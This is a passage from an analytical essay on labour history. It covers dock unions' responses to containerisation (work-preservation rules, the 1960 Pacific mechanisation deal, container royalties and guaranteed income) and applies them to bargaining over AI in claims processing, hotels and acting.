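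By the late 1960s, companies called consolidators were combining small shipments into full containers at inland warehouses, using cheaper labour than the ILA's. The union responded with the Rules on Containers of 1969, which applied within 50 miles of the port to containers that shipping lines owned or leased. ILA members had to pack and unpack these containers at the pier unless the cargo owner's own employees did the work. Goods bound for at least 30 days' storage in a public warehouse were also exempt.

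A shipping line owed $1,000 for every container that passed the pier in breach of the rules. In 1973 the parties added that lines could not supply containers to companies that broke the rules. ILA members sometimes emptied a container that a consolidator had just packed and repacked it.

Consolidators and truckers complained to the labour board that the shipping lines had agreed to boycott them. The board sided with them, reasoning that packing containers at inland warehouses had never been longshoremen's work. In 1980 the Supreme Court found that the board should instead have looked at what longshoremen did before containers and how the new work related to that. Under the Court's test, a work-preservation clause is lawful only if it aims to keep work that the union's members have traditionally done and the employer that signs it has the power to assign them that work.

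On its second attempt, the board approved most of the rules but objected to their use against certain truckers and warehouses. It reasoned that containers had eliminated the longshoremen's part of that work, so the union had nothing left to preserve. The Court rejected this too, by six votes to three, in 1985. A union may try to keep work that a new technology has made unnecessary, and harm to outside companies does not make its clause illegal unless the union seeks that harm.

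The 1985 decision is probably the most useful dock ruling for a union bargaining over AI. Employers will often argue that once software can draft a document, the drafting job no longer exists and there is nothing to protect. The union may still bargain for that work under the decision.

The ILA won in the Supreme Court, but shipping lines later had to stop imposing the rules on their customers. The lines had written the rules into their tariffs, the published terms on which they carry cargo. In 1987 a different regulator, the Federal Maritime Commission, ruled that this discriminated unfairly against some customers, since two shippers of the same goods could face different terms depending on who packed the container and where. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1988. The rules were still lawful between the union and the employers.

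Article VII of USMX's contract still keeps them in effect, until 2030, and Appendix B reprints them as the parties amended them on May 27, 1980, less than a month before the first Supreme Court ruling. Reprinting them cannot undo the commission's decision, and another passage in Article VII suggests that they now secure little of the work. The parties agree there that "any chance of reacquiring" the packing and unpacking of containers would require a dedicated workforce, paid at rates close to those of local competitors and working "without any restrictive rules".

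Newer parts of Article VII look more useful. Carriers and terminal operators may not give traditional ILA work to a company they have an interest in unless that company uses workers under the contract. If technology allows work to leave the terminal, the employer must notify the union and move the work to a site in the port area staffed by ILA members. Monitoring a terminal's gate cameras from an office in another state would conflict with this clause. Both promises concern work that the signing companies control, and neither requires an outside shipper to change how it packs its goods.

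### The Leatherman terminal

A dispute in Charleston tested how far "traditional work" extends. In 2021 South Carolina's ports authority opened the Hugh K. Leatherman terminal. At its older terminals, the authority's own non-union employees ran the cranes and ILA members did the rest of the longshore work. The authority planned the same division at Leatherman, but the ILA maintained that its contract reserved all the work at a new terminal for its members. The union sued USMX and two shipping lines whose ships had called at Leatherman, seeking $300 million, and container lines largely avoided the terminal while the case continued.

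The ports authority argued before the labour board that the union was using the shipping lines to take jobs its members had never held in Charleston. The board ruled for the ILA in December 2022. A divided federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. The size of the bargaining unit decided the case, because ILA members ran cranes in other ports from Maine to Texas and stood to lose that work if cargo moved to Leatherman. Although the shipping lines could not assign jobs at a state-run terminal, they could choose where to send their ships.

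That second point is weaker because, if the power to take business elsewhere counts as control over the work, many boycotts could pass as work preservation. A board with different members might also set a different limit. The current contract is less open to dispute. It allows existing divisions of labour to continue but requires ILA members to do the covered work at any new facility, and a terminal that has never handled such work counts as new.

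Few unions could make the same argument about AI. A union that represents one newspaper's staff can claim only the work done at that newspaper. If the owner opens an AI-assisted news site in another city, its members have no tradition of work there to preserve.

### A ban on buying from an AI vendor

Suppose the insurer's clerks want a clause that keeps out the company selling the claims system. The safest version would leave the company unnamed and bar the insurer from using AI to assess claims that members of the unit now assess. The company would still lose a customer, but the clause would cover work that the insurer controls and its clerks already do. The nearest precedent is *National Woodwork* (1967), in which Philadelphia carpenters refused to hang doors that a factory had already cut and fitted. The Supreme Court allowed the refusal because carpenters had traditionally done the cutting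 and fitting on site.

If the clause instead barred all purchases from one named vendor, the union would find it harder to justify. The ban would cover that vendor's accounting software, which no clerk's job depends on, while a rival's system could still replace every clerk. A judge could infer that the union's real dispute was with the vendor, especially if union leaders had publicly attacked the company's labour practices.

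A promise by the insurer to boycott the vendor until it recognised a union for the people who label its training data would almost certainly be illegal, because the vendor is not a party to the contract and the boycott would not protect any clerk's job. The clerks' union could lawfully ask the insurer to send the clerks' work only to outside companies that match their pay and benefits. Courts have accepted such clauses because they remove the incentive to send the work out and leave the contractor's workers free to choose whether to unionise.

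A union that strikes to obtain or enforce an illegal boycott can face a court order to stop, and the companies it harmed can sue for damages. A small local might not survive the damages a large software company could claim.

Even careful wording won't help if the employer has no choice about the technology. In a 1977 case, steamfitters in New York refused to install heating units that came with factory-fitted pipes, because their contract reserved that piping for them to do by hand, as they traditionally had. They lost because the general contractor had specified the units, so their own employer, a subcontractor, had no piping work to give them. Many employers today also use technology that another company chose. A hotel may have to use the scheduling software that its franchise chain prescribes, and a call-centre contractor may have to use whatever system its client installs. Their workers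 can bargain over how local managers use the software, but refusing to work with it could be illegal unless the company that chose it is also bound by their contract.

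## Trading work rules for guarantees, as on the Pacific coast in 1960

A union that can make new machinery expensive to introduce can also offer to stop doing so for money. The ILWU did this in 1960, when it gave up its work rules in exchange for payment from the Pacific coast employers.

The rules were worth money because they created work. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight on jobs that mostly needed two to four men at a time. Four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards, a practice known as "four-on, four-off". By 1957 the union's president, Harry Bridges, and its other leaders doubted that they could protect such customs much longer. Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) reports that they had watched trucks and railways take coastal cargo from the ships and feared the government would impose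 worse terms. The leaders decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that members had in the rules.

Employers and the union took three years to complete the trade, including a trial period. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers agreed in 1959 to pay $1.5 million into a fund in return for permission to bring in labour-saving devices. They also promised to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 size, apart from normal attrition, and to leave gang sizes unchanged for up to a year while the two sides worked out a permanent deal. The negotiators then struggled to agree on what the employers were buying and how much they should pay.

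### What the employers bought

The text on the Pacific Maritime Association's website begins with the employers' new rights. They could change working methods, use labour-saving devices and direct the work through their own representatives. No contract or dispatching rule could require "the hiring of unnecessary men", and the agreement ruled out four-on, four-off by name. Three sets of rules changed most:

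- **Sling loads.** Since 1937 a sling had carried no more than 2,100 pounds of many commodities. That limit now applied only to loads that longshoremen built under the old conditions, with the same number of men. Wherever the operation had changed, the employer set the load within safe and practical limits.
- **Multiple handling.** Longshoremen had been entitled to unload a pallet onto the pier and build the load again on another pallet before it went aboard. Employers could now send a loaded pallet straight from truck to ship.
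- **Gangs.** The minimum crew in the hold fell from eight to four. Employers had to add two men to unload cargo by hand and four to load it by hand, so a gang loading sacks still had eight.

The ILWU traded away its control over the amount of work but kept its jurisdiction, the exclusive right to whatever work remained. An employer could decide that nobody needed to sort cargo or stack it on the dock, but if the employer wanted it done, only longshoremen could do it.

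Paragraph 33 is the important provision for later machines. An employer that introduced a new method had to discuss the number of men with the union. If they could not agree at coast level, the employer could use its own number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure and, if necessary, to an arbitrator. If the union wanted eight men on a new forklift operation and the employer wanted six, six would work it, and the employer could cite every ship they finished without trouble as evidence that six were enough. Under the current ILA contract, the dispute has to be resolved before the employer can go ahead.

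The union's main protection was the ban on speed-up, but the definition expressly excluded extra output that came from new devices, better organisation or the removal of work restrictions. A gang could not complain just because it moved twice as much cargo; somebody had to show that a particular man was working too hard.

### The price and the guarantee

In return, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million from 1959, for a total of $29 million. Longshore labour cost about $98 million in 1960, according to PMA figures in Keesling's study, so the annual payment added roughly 5 per cent.

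Part of the money went to men who retired. Under a supplement of November 1961, a man with 25 years' service received $7,920 at 65, on top of his pension, or $220 a month for three years if he left at 62. The union and the PMA could also agree to make older men retire early, with an extra $100 a month. Both benefits helped shrink the workforce without layoffs. The settlement prohibited layoffs of fully registered men when higher productivity was the cause.

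The rest of the money paid for a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week at the basic rate, even if machines left less work than that. Several limits made the guarantee much weaker than it sounds.

It covered "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition". It excluded probationary and casual workers and anyone who registered later, so the protected group could only shrink.

The guarantee also depended on why hours fell. It covered work lost through changes that the agreement allowed, but not through "a drop in tonnage due to a decline in economic activity". The parties would decide the cause port by port. That would be difficult if a port lost ships to a neighbour with better cranes, because machinery in another port would have caused the drop in tonnage.

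If the annual payments could not cover all the benefits, everyone's benefits were to shrink in proportion. The employers had promised a sum of money, so the men bore the risk that mechanisation would eliminate more work than the negotiators expected.

The 1961 supplement added tests for individuals. A man needed three years of full registration and at least 93 per cent of his group's average hours. He also had to have worked, or received credit for, 30 hours or more in eight of the previous twelve weeks. A man whose work had fallen to 25 hours a week for a whole season would have failed this last test unless the plan credited him with extra hours, although a guarantee might be expected to help someone in his position. Unemployment insurance and earnings from other jobs reduced the payment to anyone who qualified.

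### A penalty that fell on the union

The agreement also let the employers withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund as a penalty if the ILWU or one of its locals defied a ruling under the agreement or stopped work in violation of it. The employers did not have to make up the money later. If the two sides disagreed about the amount, the coast arbitrator set it.

The maximum penalty was about one day's share of the $5 million. Spread over roughly 10,000 full-time men, it came to about $1.40 each, or the cost of about 20 minutes' labour, so it probably would not have stopped men with a serious grievance. But it was easy to collect because the employers already held the money and only had to keep it, whereas a union that wins a fine has to get an employer to pay. A stoppage in one port also affected men in the others, because a local that walked out in Portland reduced the fund for men in San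 Diego who had stayed at work.

Employers faced no matching daily charge. If a company overloaded its slings, the union could file a grievance while its members worked on.

### Why nobody drew on the guarantee

By 1966 the part of the fund set aside for the guarantee had grown to $13 million, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nobody had received any of it.

The following figures, which Keesling took from the PMA's annual report, show why. They include the full weight of general cargo and one-fifth of the weight of dry bulk cargo.

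| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Dockworkers moved 40 per cent more cargo per hour in 1966 than in 1960, but the amount of cargo grew by 57 per cent, so they worked more hours. Carlsson attributes much of the cargo growth to the Vietnam War. Keesling warns that such indices are crude because the mix of cargo also changed, but the rise in hours does not depend on how cargo is measured.

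The early gains came less from machinery than the agreement's name suggests. Air Freight News recounts that the ILWU accused employers of raising output by giving the men more work without mechanising, and that in 1963 the union, which had already agreed to accept machines, demanded forklifts and other equipment. On the piers, men called the heavier slings "Bridges loads".

Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, cites a union bulletin for a 20 per cent rise in the Pacific coast accident rate in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. One year's figures cannot establish the cause, but they fit the complaint. Weir, a fierce opponent of Bridges, also writes that the agreement abolished the sling limit even for cargo that men still moved by hand. The agreement's text, however, kept the old limit where nothing else had changed. Employers could easily escape that limit,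 because bringing a machine onto the dock to move cargo, or adding men to handle it, counted as a change of operation and allowed them to order bigger loads.

### The 1966 renewal

The PMA opened the next negotiation by offering higher wages and half of the wage cost it saved by removing further restrictions. The union asked for larger gangs and a $15,000 payment at retirement. They settled on another fixed sum, $6.9 million a year for five years, or $34.5 million in total. A man with 25 years' service could now leave at 62 with $13,000, and the normal pension rose from $165 to $235 a month. Those who qualified but worked past 63 lost $83.33 of the lump sum for each extra month, up to a total of $3,000.

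The new contract had no wage guarantee. The unused $13 million became a bonus, worth about $1,223 to each of 8,726 longshoremen, and clerks belonged to the same fund. Work had been plentiful and the guarantee had paid nothing in five years, so it must have looked like a poor use of the money. But hours fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1970 as containers spread, so the men had given up the guarantee shortly before they needed it.

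Weir reports that 42 per cent of the union's longshoremen voted against the renewal. It failed in four large ports: Wilmington (in the Los Angeles harbour area), Portland, Seattle and Tacoma. San Francisco voted heavily in favour, but Weir points out that the voters there included retired members, who would not have to handle the heavier sling loads.

The second fund also ran short. By July 1970 the parties could see that it would be empty within a year, and they cut back death and disability benefits. Men who wanted the retirement payment had to commit to leaving by July 1971. According to the union, claims exceeded what remained by about $890,000. The employers did not agree to cover the gap until 1972, as part of a strike settlement.

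### Steady men and the strike of 1971–72

Containers created another problem for the union. The dispatch hall sent men to different employers as work came up, but companies that had bought expensive cranes wanted the same skilled operators every day. They began to keep "steady men" who worked almost entirely for one firm. The union maintained that choosing men was the hall's job. A crane driver who knows the terminal is safer and faster, but one who depends on a single company for steady income has less reason to join a stoppage on behalf of everyone else.

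On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshore workers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. They and the employers disagreed about wages, steady men, the right to pack and unpack containers, and a new pay guarantee. In October, President Nixon's administration obtained a court order that sent the strikers back to work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1974 supplement, *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach stayed tied up even then over who could select about 300 steady men. The coastwide strike resumed in January and ended on February 21, 1972, after 134 days in all.

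According to Keesling, the PMA wanted to limit its payments for the guarantee to $6 million a year, and the union rejected any ceiling. The two sides also argued over a new charge of $1 per long ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. The employers wanted to spend it on the guarantee, while the union wanted it for additional benefits. The settlement capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year and put the container money towards that amount.

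The new guarantee was much better than the old one, promising 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to probationary ones. A man qualified if his paid hours came to at least 80 per cent of the average for his class in his local. Because he was compared only with his colleagues, payroll records could settle the matter, and nobody had to establish whether a crane or a recession had reduced the work. In 1973 the parties dropped that comparison too and required only that he be available for work from Monday to Friday.

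Carlsson judges that the strikers ended up with little more than the employers had offered at the start. That seems right about steady men, since an arbitrator limited each of them to 22 days a month with one employer but let employers keep using them. The judgment is less fair about the guarantee, because the union had turned down the employers' April 1971 offer mainly for its lack of job security, and the final contract provided some.

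The federal government then undid part of the settlement. The Pay Board, which enforced Nixon's wage controls, cut the first raise from 72 cents an hour to 42 and limited the first-year cost of the guarantee to 9.9 cents an hour. In May 1972 a federal judge struck down the container charge after freight companies complained to the labour board.

The guarantee was tightly capped. From 1973 the employers contributed $6 million a year, released in weekly instalments of $115,385. If claims exceeded that amount in any week, everyone's payments were cut. A full guarantee at that summer's basic rate was $198 a week, so an instalment would have supported about 580 men with no work, out of some 13,000 on the coast. It could have supported more men if they were short by only a few hours. The employers also kept the old penalty. Keesling reports that they could withhold the entire instalment for each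 week in which the union breached the contract.

The plan has outlasted every contract since. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* page advertises guaranteed pay for up to 40 hours a week.

### Whether the union sold too cheaply

Bridges and his colleagues treated the work rules as an asset that was losing value. They could fight new methods pier by pier for some years, but they expected this to end in a showdown with the employers, when the wider labour movement had isolated them and the government was hostile. They preferred to sell the rules while the employers still had to pay for them. Much of what followed supports their judgment. The workforce shrank mostly through attrition. The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, and the union and employers restricted recruitment to protect those already there.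 Dissent's *The West Coast Longshore Contract*, an indignant reply to the writer Harvey Swados's attack on the plan, accused him of listing the plan's faults without mentioning what the men received.

Carlsson, the source of the critics' best-known figures, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million under the first contract and paid $29 million, or roughly one dollar for every seven it saved. Keesling calculates savings by multiplying the extra hours each year's cargo would have required at the 1960 pace by that year's labour cost. The total reaches nearly $4.1 billion by 1977. The same method gives about $160 million for 1961 to 1966, so Carlsson's $200 million estimate is at least plausible.

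But such calculations assume that shipping companies would have moved all that cargo at the old pace and the new wages. At that pace, the cargo of 1977 would have taken more than 67 million hours of work, nearly three times as many as the men worked in 1960. Customers would surely have shipped less, or used other routes, long before the hours rose that high.

Labour cost per ton is a better measure of who gained. It was slightly higher in 1966 than in 1960, because hourly pay and benefits had risen about as fast as output. Consumer prices rose by nearly a tenth over those years, so employers gained a little in real terms, and they also got their ships out of port sooner. Still, the men seem to have received much of the benefit of the first contract through their wages. Under the second contract, labour cost per ton fell 31 per cent between 1966 and 1970, and the men no longer had a guarantee.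 If the union accepted too little for its work rules, it probably did so in 1966.

The union might have done better with a share of the savings than with a fixed sum. Half of the $160 million saved would have been $80 million, nearly three times the $29 million that the first fund received. But the union would have had to rely on the employers' figures, and a slump in trade could have left it with less than $29 million. Neither side knew in 1960 that a war would bring more cargo to the piers.

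Some objections were to the sale itself, whatever the amount. Eric Hoffer, a writer then working as a longshoreman, said that "this generation has no right to give away, or sell for money," the conditions that an earlier generation had won. More than a third of the members voted against the first agreement, and Carlsson reports that younger workers were especially critical. Otto Hagel and Louis Goldblatt, a senior ILWU officer, partly conceded the point in *Men and Machines*, a book excerpted by the Oakland Museum of California. They wrote that the negotiators had taken care of the longshoremen then at work but did not have all the answers for the future.

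### A guarantee clause for claims clerks

The insurer with 60 claims clerks could sign a contract modelled on the 1960 guarantee. It might read: "Every clerk employed today will receive at least 35 hours' pay a week if AI reduces the available work. This does not apply if the work falls because of a decline in business."

Suppose the 60 clerks each work 35 hours a week, or 2,100 hours in total, and settle three claims an hour, or 6,300 a week. A year after the AI system arrives, they settle four an hour, but only 5,040 claims come in each week. The work now takes 1,260 hours, or 21 per clerk, which is 14 fewer than before. How many of those 14 hours were lost to the AI system, and how many to the drop in claims?

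The insurer would calculate the effect of the decline in business first. At the old speed, 5,040 claims would have taken 1,680 hours, or 28 per clerk, so each clerk would have lost seven hours anyway and the insurer would owe only the other seven. The union would calculate the effect of AI first. If business had held steady, 6,300 claims at the new speed would have taken 1,575 hours, or 26.25 per clerk, so AI alone would have removed 8.75 hours. Both calculations are correct, and the clause does not specify which to use. At $30 an hour, the difference is worth $3,150 a week across the group.

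The dispute is harder to settle if the two sides disagree about why the numbers changed. The union may discover that a chatbot on the insurer's website now settles small claims before a clerk sees them. In that case AI also caused the "decline in business", and the insurer owes all 14 hours. The insurer may answer that customers left for a cheaper competitor, and that the clerks got faster because of simpler forms and better training. An arbitrator could reasonably choose any figure from zero to 14 hours, and nearly all the evidence would be on the insurer's computers.

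Better drafting would narrow the range. The clause could set the baseline for claims and hours, state the formula, and count claims that software settles or that the insurer sends elsewhere. It could also presume that AI caused any loss of hours within, say, two years of its introduction unless the insurer proves otherwise. This presumption may help the most, because the insurer has the records and would then have to produce them.

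No formula accounts for attrition. If 15 per cent of the clerks leave each year and the insurer replaces none of them, about 37 will remain after three years, and the reduced workload needs 36. Nearly all of them would have a full week's work, so the insurer would pay almost nothing under the guarantee, but 23 jobs would be gone. A union that wants to keep the jobs also has to bargain for a minimum number of clerks.

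The clerks could instead copy the 1972 plan and ask for 35 hours' pay whenever hours fall, whatever the reason. The insurer would then have to pay for hours lost to recessions too, and would almost certainly demand a cap. With a cap of $15,000 a week, each clerk in this example would be paid for a little over 29 hours. That is more than the 28 hours they would get under the insurer's reading of the first clause, and slightly less than they would get under the union's. They would receive the money on the next payday, without a hearing.

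## Charging for the technology and guaranteeing income, as on the Atlantic coast

Pacific coast employers paid a fixed sum each year, regardless of how many machines they introduced. New York employers paid by the ton, so the ILA's income from containers grew as container use spread.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) records that in autumn 1959 the union proposed a royalty on containers. The employers offered 25 cents a ton on containerised cargo loaded or unloaded on the docks, but wanted the right to install automatic equipment and set gang sizes in return. Neither proposal succeeded, and the contract they signed that December kept the standard gang of 20 men and left the charge to a three-member arbitration board.

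### The Stein Award

On November 16, 1960, the board issued a ruling known as the Stein Award, after its chairman, Emanuel Stein. The ruling put a charge on containers that workers outside the ILA had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate per gross ton (2,240 pounds) depended on how far the owner had converted the ship to carry containers. The ruling fills two pages of the current contract's appendices.

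| Type of ship | Rate per ton | Charge on 10,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $0.35 | $3,500 |
| Partly converted: up to two hatches, or up to 40 per cent of cargo space | $0.70 | $7,000 |
| Converted beyond those limits | $1.00 | $10,000 |

The award gives no reasons for this scale, but it was presumably based on how much work each type of ship eliminated. A conventional ship carrying a few containers still needed full gangs for the rest of its cargo, while a fully converted ship needed very few men.

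The charge rose in crude steps, so an owner who converted 41 per cent of a ship's space instead of 40 paid another $3,000 on 10,000 tons, although longshoremen lost hardly any more work. The limits on space and hatches could also conflict. A ship whose three small converted hatches held 30 per cent of its cargo qualified for 70 cents a ton by space but $1 by hatches. Still, anyone could settle such an argument by inspecting the ship, and this had to be done only once per ship.

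Thomas Gleason, the union's member of the board, dissented from the rates. The employers' member, F.M. McCarthy, dissented from backdating them to July 1. All three members agreed that either side could reopen the rates from October 1961. The union would have to show that the effect of containers on jobs had increased substantially, and the employers would have to show that it had decreased substantially or had never appeared. This requirement raises the same problem of proof as the Pacific coast's wage guarantee, but the union risked less because it would still collect the old rate if it failed to prove its case. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the ILA did not use this right in the 1962 negotiations. In 1964 the employers proposed abolishing the royalty, without success.

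The charge was too small to keep containers out. According to Keesling's figures, longshore labour on the Pacific coast cost $4.94 a ton in 1960. If New York's costs were similar, the top rate was about a fifth of the labour cost, and a shipping line whose containers cut that cost by more than a fifth saved more than it paid in charges, even before counting the time its ships saved in port.

### What the royalties pay for now

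The 1960 royalty is still $1.00 a ton. When the ILA wanted more money, it generally won a new charge rather than an increase in the original one, and its contract with USMX now lists six charges.

| Charge | Rate per ton | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First royalty (1960) | $1.00 | Cash supplements to wages |
| Second royalty (1971) | $1.00 | The coastwide health plan |
| Third royalty (1977) | $1.00 | Cash supplements to wages |
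| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | The coastwide health plan |
| Fifth royalty | $0.85 | Local health, vacation and holiday plans that are short of money |
| Container freight station charge | $0.25 | Subsidies for packing by ILA members, and training |

The royalties total $5.60. The Federal Maritime Commission's filings show that the total rose from $5.10 to $5.45 in 2018, and an increase in the fifth royalty added another 15 cents in 2024.

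Nearly half of the money goes to the health plan, because containers reduced the plan's original source of income. Employers had traditionally paid for pensions and health care with a contribution for every hour worked, and containers reduced the hours. In 1968 the ILA's president told employers to either let his members pack and unpack containers or pay a royalty large enough to support the benefits. A union whose health plan depends on hours worked can lose the plan to automation, including AI, even if most of its members keep their jobs.

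The first royalty has lost most of its value to inflation. The US consumer price index averaged 29.6 in 1960 and 313.7 in 2024, so the royalty would have had to be $10.60 in 2024 to buy what $1.00 bought in 1960. All six charges together are worth about 53 cents in 1960 money, roughly half the original top rate.

The funds have survived because tonnage grew by much more than the 10.6 times needed to make up for inflation. The first container voyage from Newark, in 1956, carried 58 boxes. In 2024, the Port of New York and New Jersey handled the equivalent of about 8.7 million twenty-foot containers, including empty ones. The money is also shared among far fewer workers. During the 2012 negotiations, the employers put the previous year's average royalty payment at $15,500 per worker. A union can't count on growth like that, and the dockworkers' union could have avoided the risk by tying the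 rate to wages or prices from the start.

Cargo packed by ILA members earns a credit for all six charges. For a 20-ton load, the credit is $112, or about two hours' pay for one worker at the top rate of $54 an hour that took effect on October 1, 2026. Packing 20 tons by hand takes much longer than two hours, so a shipper with access to cheaper labour inland has little reason to bring the work back to the pier. The royalties therefore do very little to preserve ILA members' work, although they compensate members for losing it.

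Even at this level, the charges can drive some cargo away. The union and the employers accepted that the full amount made it harder for carriers using ILA labour to compete in trade with the Caribbean and neighbouring countries through Florida and Gulf ports. Since 2015, carriers in that trade have paid only 55 cents a ton in total, or $5,500 on 10,000 tons instead of $56,000. All of this money goes to the cash supplements and none to the health plan.

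### The guaranteed annual income

A royalty shared among all members does little for a member who can't get hired. To address this, the ILA secured a guaranteed annual income in exchange for accepting smaller work gangs.

In 1962 the New York employers wanted to replace the 20-man gang with gangs of 8 to 16. The union refused and struck for 39 days, and the two sides put the question off while the U.S. Department of Labor studied how the port used its workers. In 1964 a neutral board recommended trading smaller gangs for guaranteed pay, and this became the core of the next contract. Members voted the deal down in January 1965 and went on strike, then accepted it three weeks later, after union officials explained the terms at meetings. The gang fell to 18 men in April 1966 and to 17 in October 1967, and eligible men in New York were guaranteed at least 1,600 hours' pay a year.

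A man qualified if he had been paid for 700 hours in the previous year. If his earnings, including holiday and vacation pay, equalled 1,200 hours at the basic rate, the plan owed him pay for another 400 hours, less any unemployment benefit. It also deducted eight hours for each day he was unavailable, failed to report or refused work, so ten such days would have reduced the 400 hours to 320. As in the Pacific plan of 1972, payroll and hiring records were enough to settle a claim.

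In 1986, Judge Mahoney of the federal appeals court in New York described the guaranteed income plan as a supplement to wages and government benefits. Unemployment benefit counted towards the guarantee, so the state's insurance system paid part of the cost of mechanising the port.

The guarantee soon became more generous and varied by port:

- **New York** went to 2,080 hours in April 1969, which is 40 hours a week all year.
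- **Boston** matched that figure in October 1969.
- **Philadelphia** started at 1,300 hours in 1966 and had reached 1,800 by 1969.
- **Baltimore** introduced a guarantee of 1,800 hours in 1969.
- **Hampton Roads** began with 1,600 that year and added 100 a year later.

Employers outside New York had said they could not afford to guarantee 2,080 hours of pay a year. At New York's basic rate of $4.60 an hour in 1970, that guarantee was worth $9,568 per man, so a thousand men with no work could have cost the port up to $9.6 million a year before deductions.

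The plan also gave men less reason to work. Until a man reached 2,080 hours, each hour he worked reduced his supplement by an hour's pay and left his income unchanged. The usual complaint in New York was that men checked in at the hiring centre, avoided being picked, and spent the day at home or in another job. The penalties for refusing work were meant to prevent this, and Boston's were steeper. A man there lost one day's pay for his first refusal in a year, two for the second, three for the third and four for each one after that. Four refusals cost him ten days' pay, compared with four days' pay in New York.

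Boston also closed its plan to anyone hired after October 1, 1968, so it would end when the men already covered had retired. In New York, the 2004–2010 contract between NYSA, the local employers' association, and the ILA still provided for the fund, which was meant to help "longshoremen whose work opportunities were eroded by containerization". A man who qualified at 25 in 1966 would have been 63 when that contract began. New York law still counts guaranteed-wage payments as actual work when the waterfront commission decides who may stay on the port's register.

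Employers gained less from smaller gangs than they might have expected. Under the same 2004 contract, a container operation using yard tractors required 16 people, with 10 working at any one time while the other six rested. The gang had shrunk by only one more person since 1967, although the work had changed greatly.

### Choosing what to count for an AI charge

The container royalty was easy to collect because nobody could hide a container from the ILA, whose members lifted it and whose clerks recorded it. Carriers also had good reasons to keep accurate weights, which they needed to bill customers and load ships safely.

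The contract made the charge even harder to evade. Each container is charged once in the continental United States, at the port where ILA members first handle it, and one central fund collects the money. If a company outside USMX doesn't pay, the stevedore has to. If the parties can no longer make the payments in their present form, for example because of a legal challenge, the container rules require them to substitute another charge that raises the same amount.

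AI use has no unit of measure as obvious as a ton of cargo. The insurer with 60 claims clerks could agree to pay by the seat, the query, the hour saved or the claim, but each measure has weaknesses.

**Seats** are licenses for individual users of the software. The vendor's invoice shows how many there are, so the union could check the number easily. But the charge falls as clerks leave. At $50 per seat per month, the insurer pays $3,000 for 60 seats, but only $1,000 once the software has replaced 40 clerks. A system that works with no human user might need only one seat.

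**Queries** are requests to the AI model. One claim might take a single long query or fifty short ones, so a programmer could sharply reduce a per-query charge by combining them, without changing anyone's workload. If an insurer ran the model on its own computers, the union would also have no outside vendor's bill to inspect.

Hours saved are the closest measure of what the clerks have lost. However, the two sides would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which could lead to the same dispute as a guarantee that covers only hours lost to technology.

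For an insurer, claims settled are the nearest equivalent to tons. Each has a number, a date and usually a payment, which the insurer must record for its accounts. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and settles three claims an hour costs $10 a claim. A charge of a fifth of that, roughly the proportion the top container rate represented, would be $2. If AI settled 2,500 claims a week without a clerk, the insurer would pay $5,000 in charges and save about $25,000 in wages.

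The insurer could still try to avoid paying. It might have a clerk click "approve" on 200 recommendations an hour and call each one a human decision. The contract could address this with tiered rates like Stein's, charging the full rate if no clerk handled the claim and half if a clerk only approved what the system proposed. The insurer might also merge several claims into a single file, which the contract could deal with by counting payments to customers instead of files. If the insurer passed the work to a sister company, the contract could follow the dock container rules, which treat an affiliate's containers as the carrier's own.

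A simpler option is to charge for every claim, whether a person or software settles it. With 6,300 claims a week, 80 cents each would raise about the same $5,000, and nobody would need to define AI or prove that the insurer had used it. But the insurer would probably resist paying before it had automated anything, and because it would owe no more after automating, the charge would do nothing to slow the change.

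Much office and professional work can't be counted the way cargo is counted in tons. A hospital could count the notes that its software drafts, but there is no similar unit for a nurse's or an editor's judgement. For such work, a minimum number of staff or a payment to each person who loses a job may be easier to enforce than a royalty.

### Severance for hotel workers

The Center for American Progress reports in *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs* that the Culinary Workers Union's late 2023 contracts give casino and hotel staff in Las Vegas $2,000 for every year of service if "technology or AI" eliminates their role. A receptionist with 15 years' service would receive $30,000.

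The length of service is easy to check. But as under the 1960 Pacific guarantee, the employer can avoid paying, here by blaming the cuts on slow business or by not replacing receptionists who leave. The severance protects people from sudden dismissal, but unlike a royalty, it brings in no money when the technology spreads without causing dismissals.

### Pay for digital replicas and synthetic performers

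Film and television actors have negotiated something closer to a royalty for digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of real performers that can appear in scenes the performers never played. Under the 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, a producer who makes a replica of an actor already working on a film pays the actor for the number of days the producer decides the scenes would have taken in person. The actor also receives residuals, which are further payments when a film or programme is reused.

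This is a charge on hours saved, and the employer estimates those hours. If a producer decides that a scene would have taken two days and the actor thinks four, the actor needs evidence. Video-game performers have better access to it. Their contract requires employers to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how they calculated the pay, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

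SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, improved the film and television terms in 2026, in a contract that members ratified with over 91 per cent in favour, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports. It runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out two changes that matter most for pay:

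- Producers can now build a replica from the film's own footage without scanning the actor. The contract makes clear that such a replica carries the same protections and pay as a scanned one, which closes an easy way to avoid the charge.
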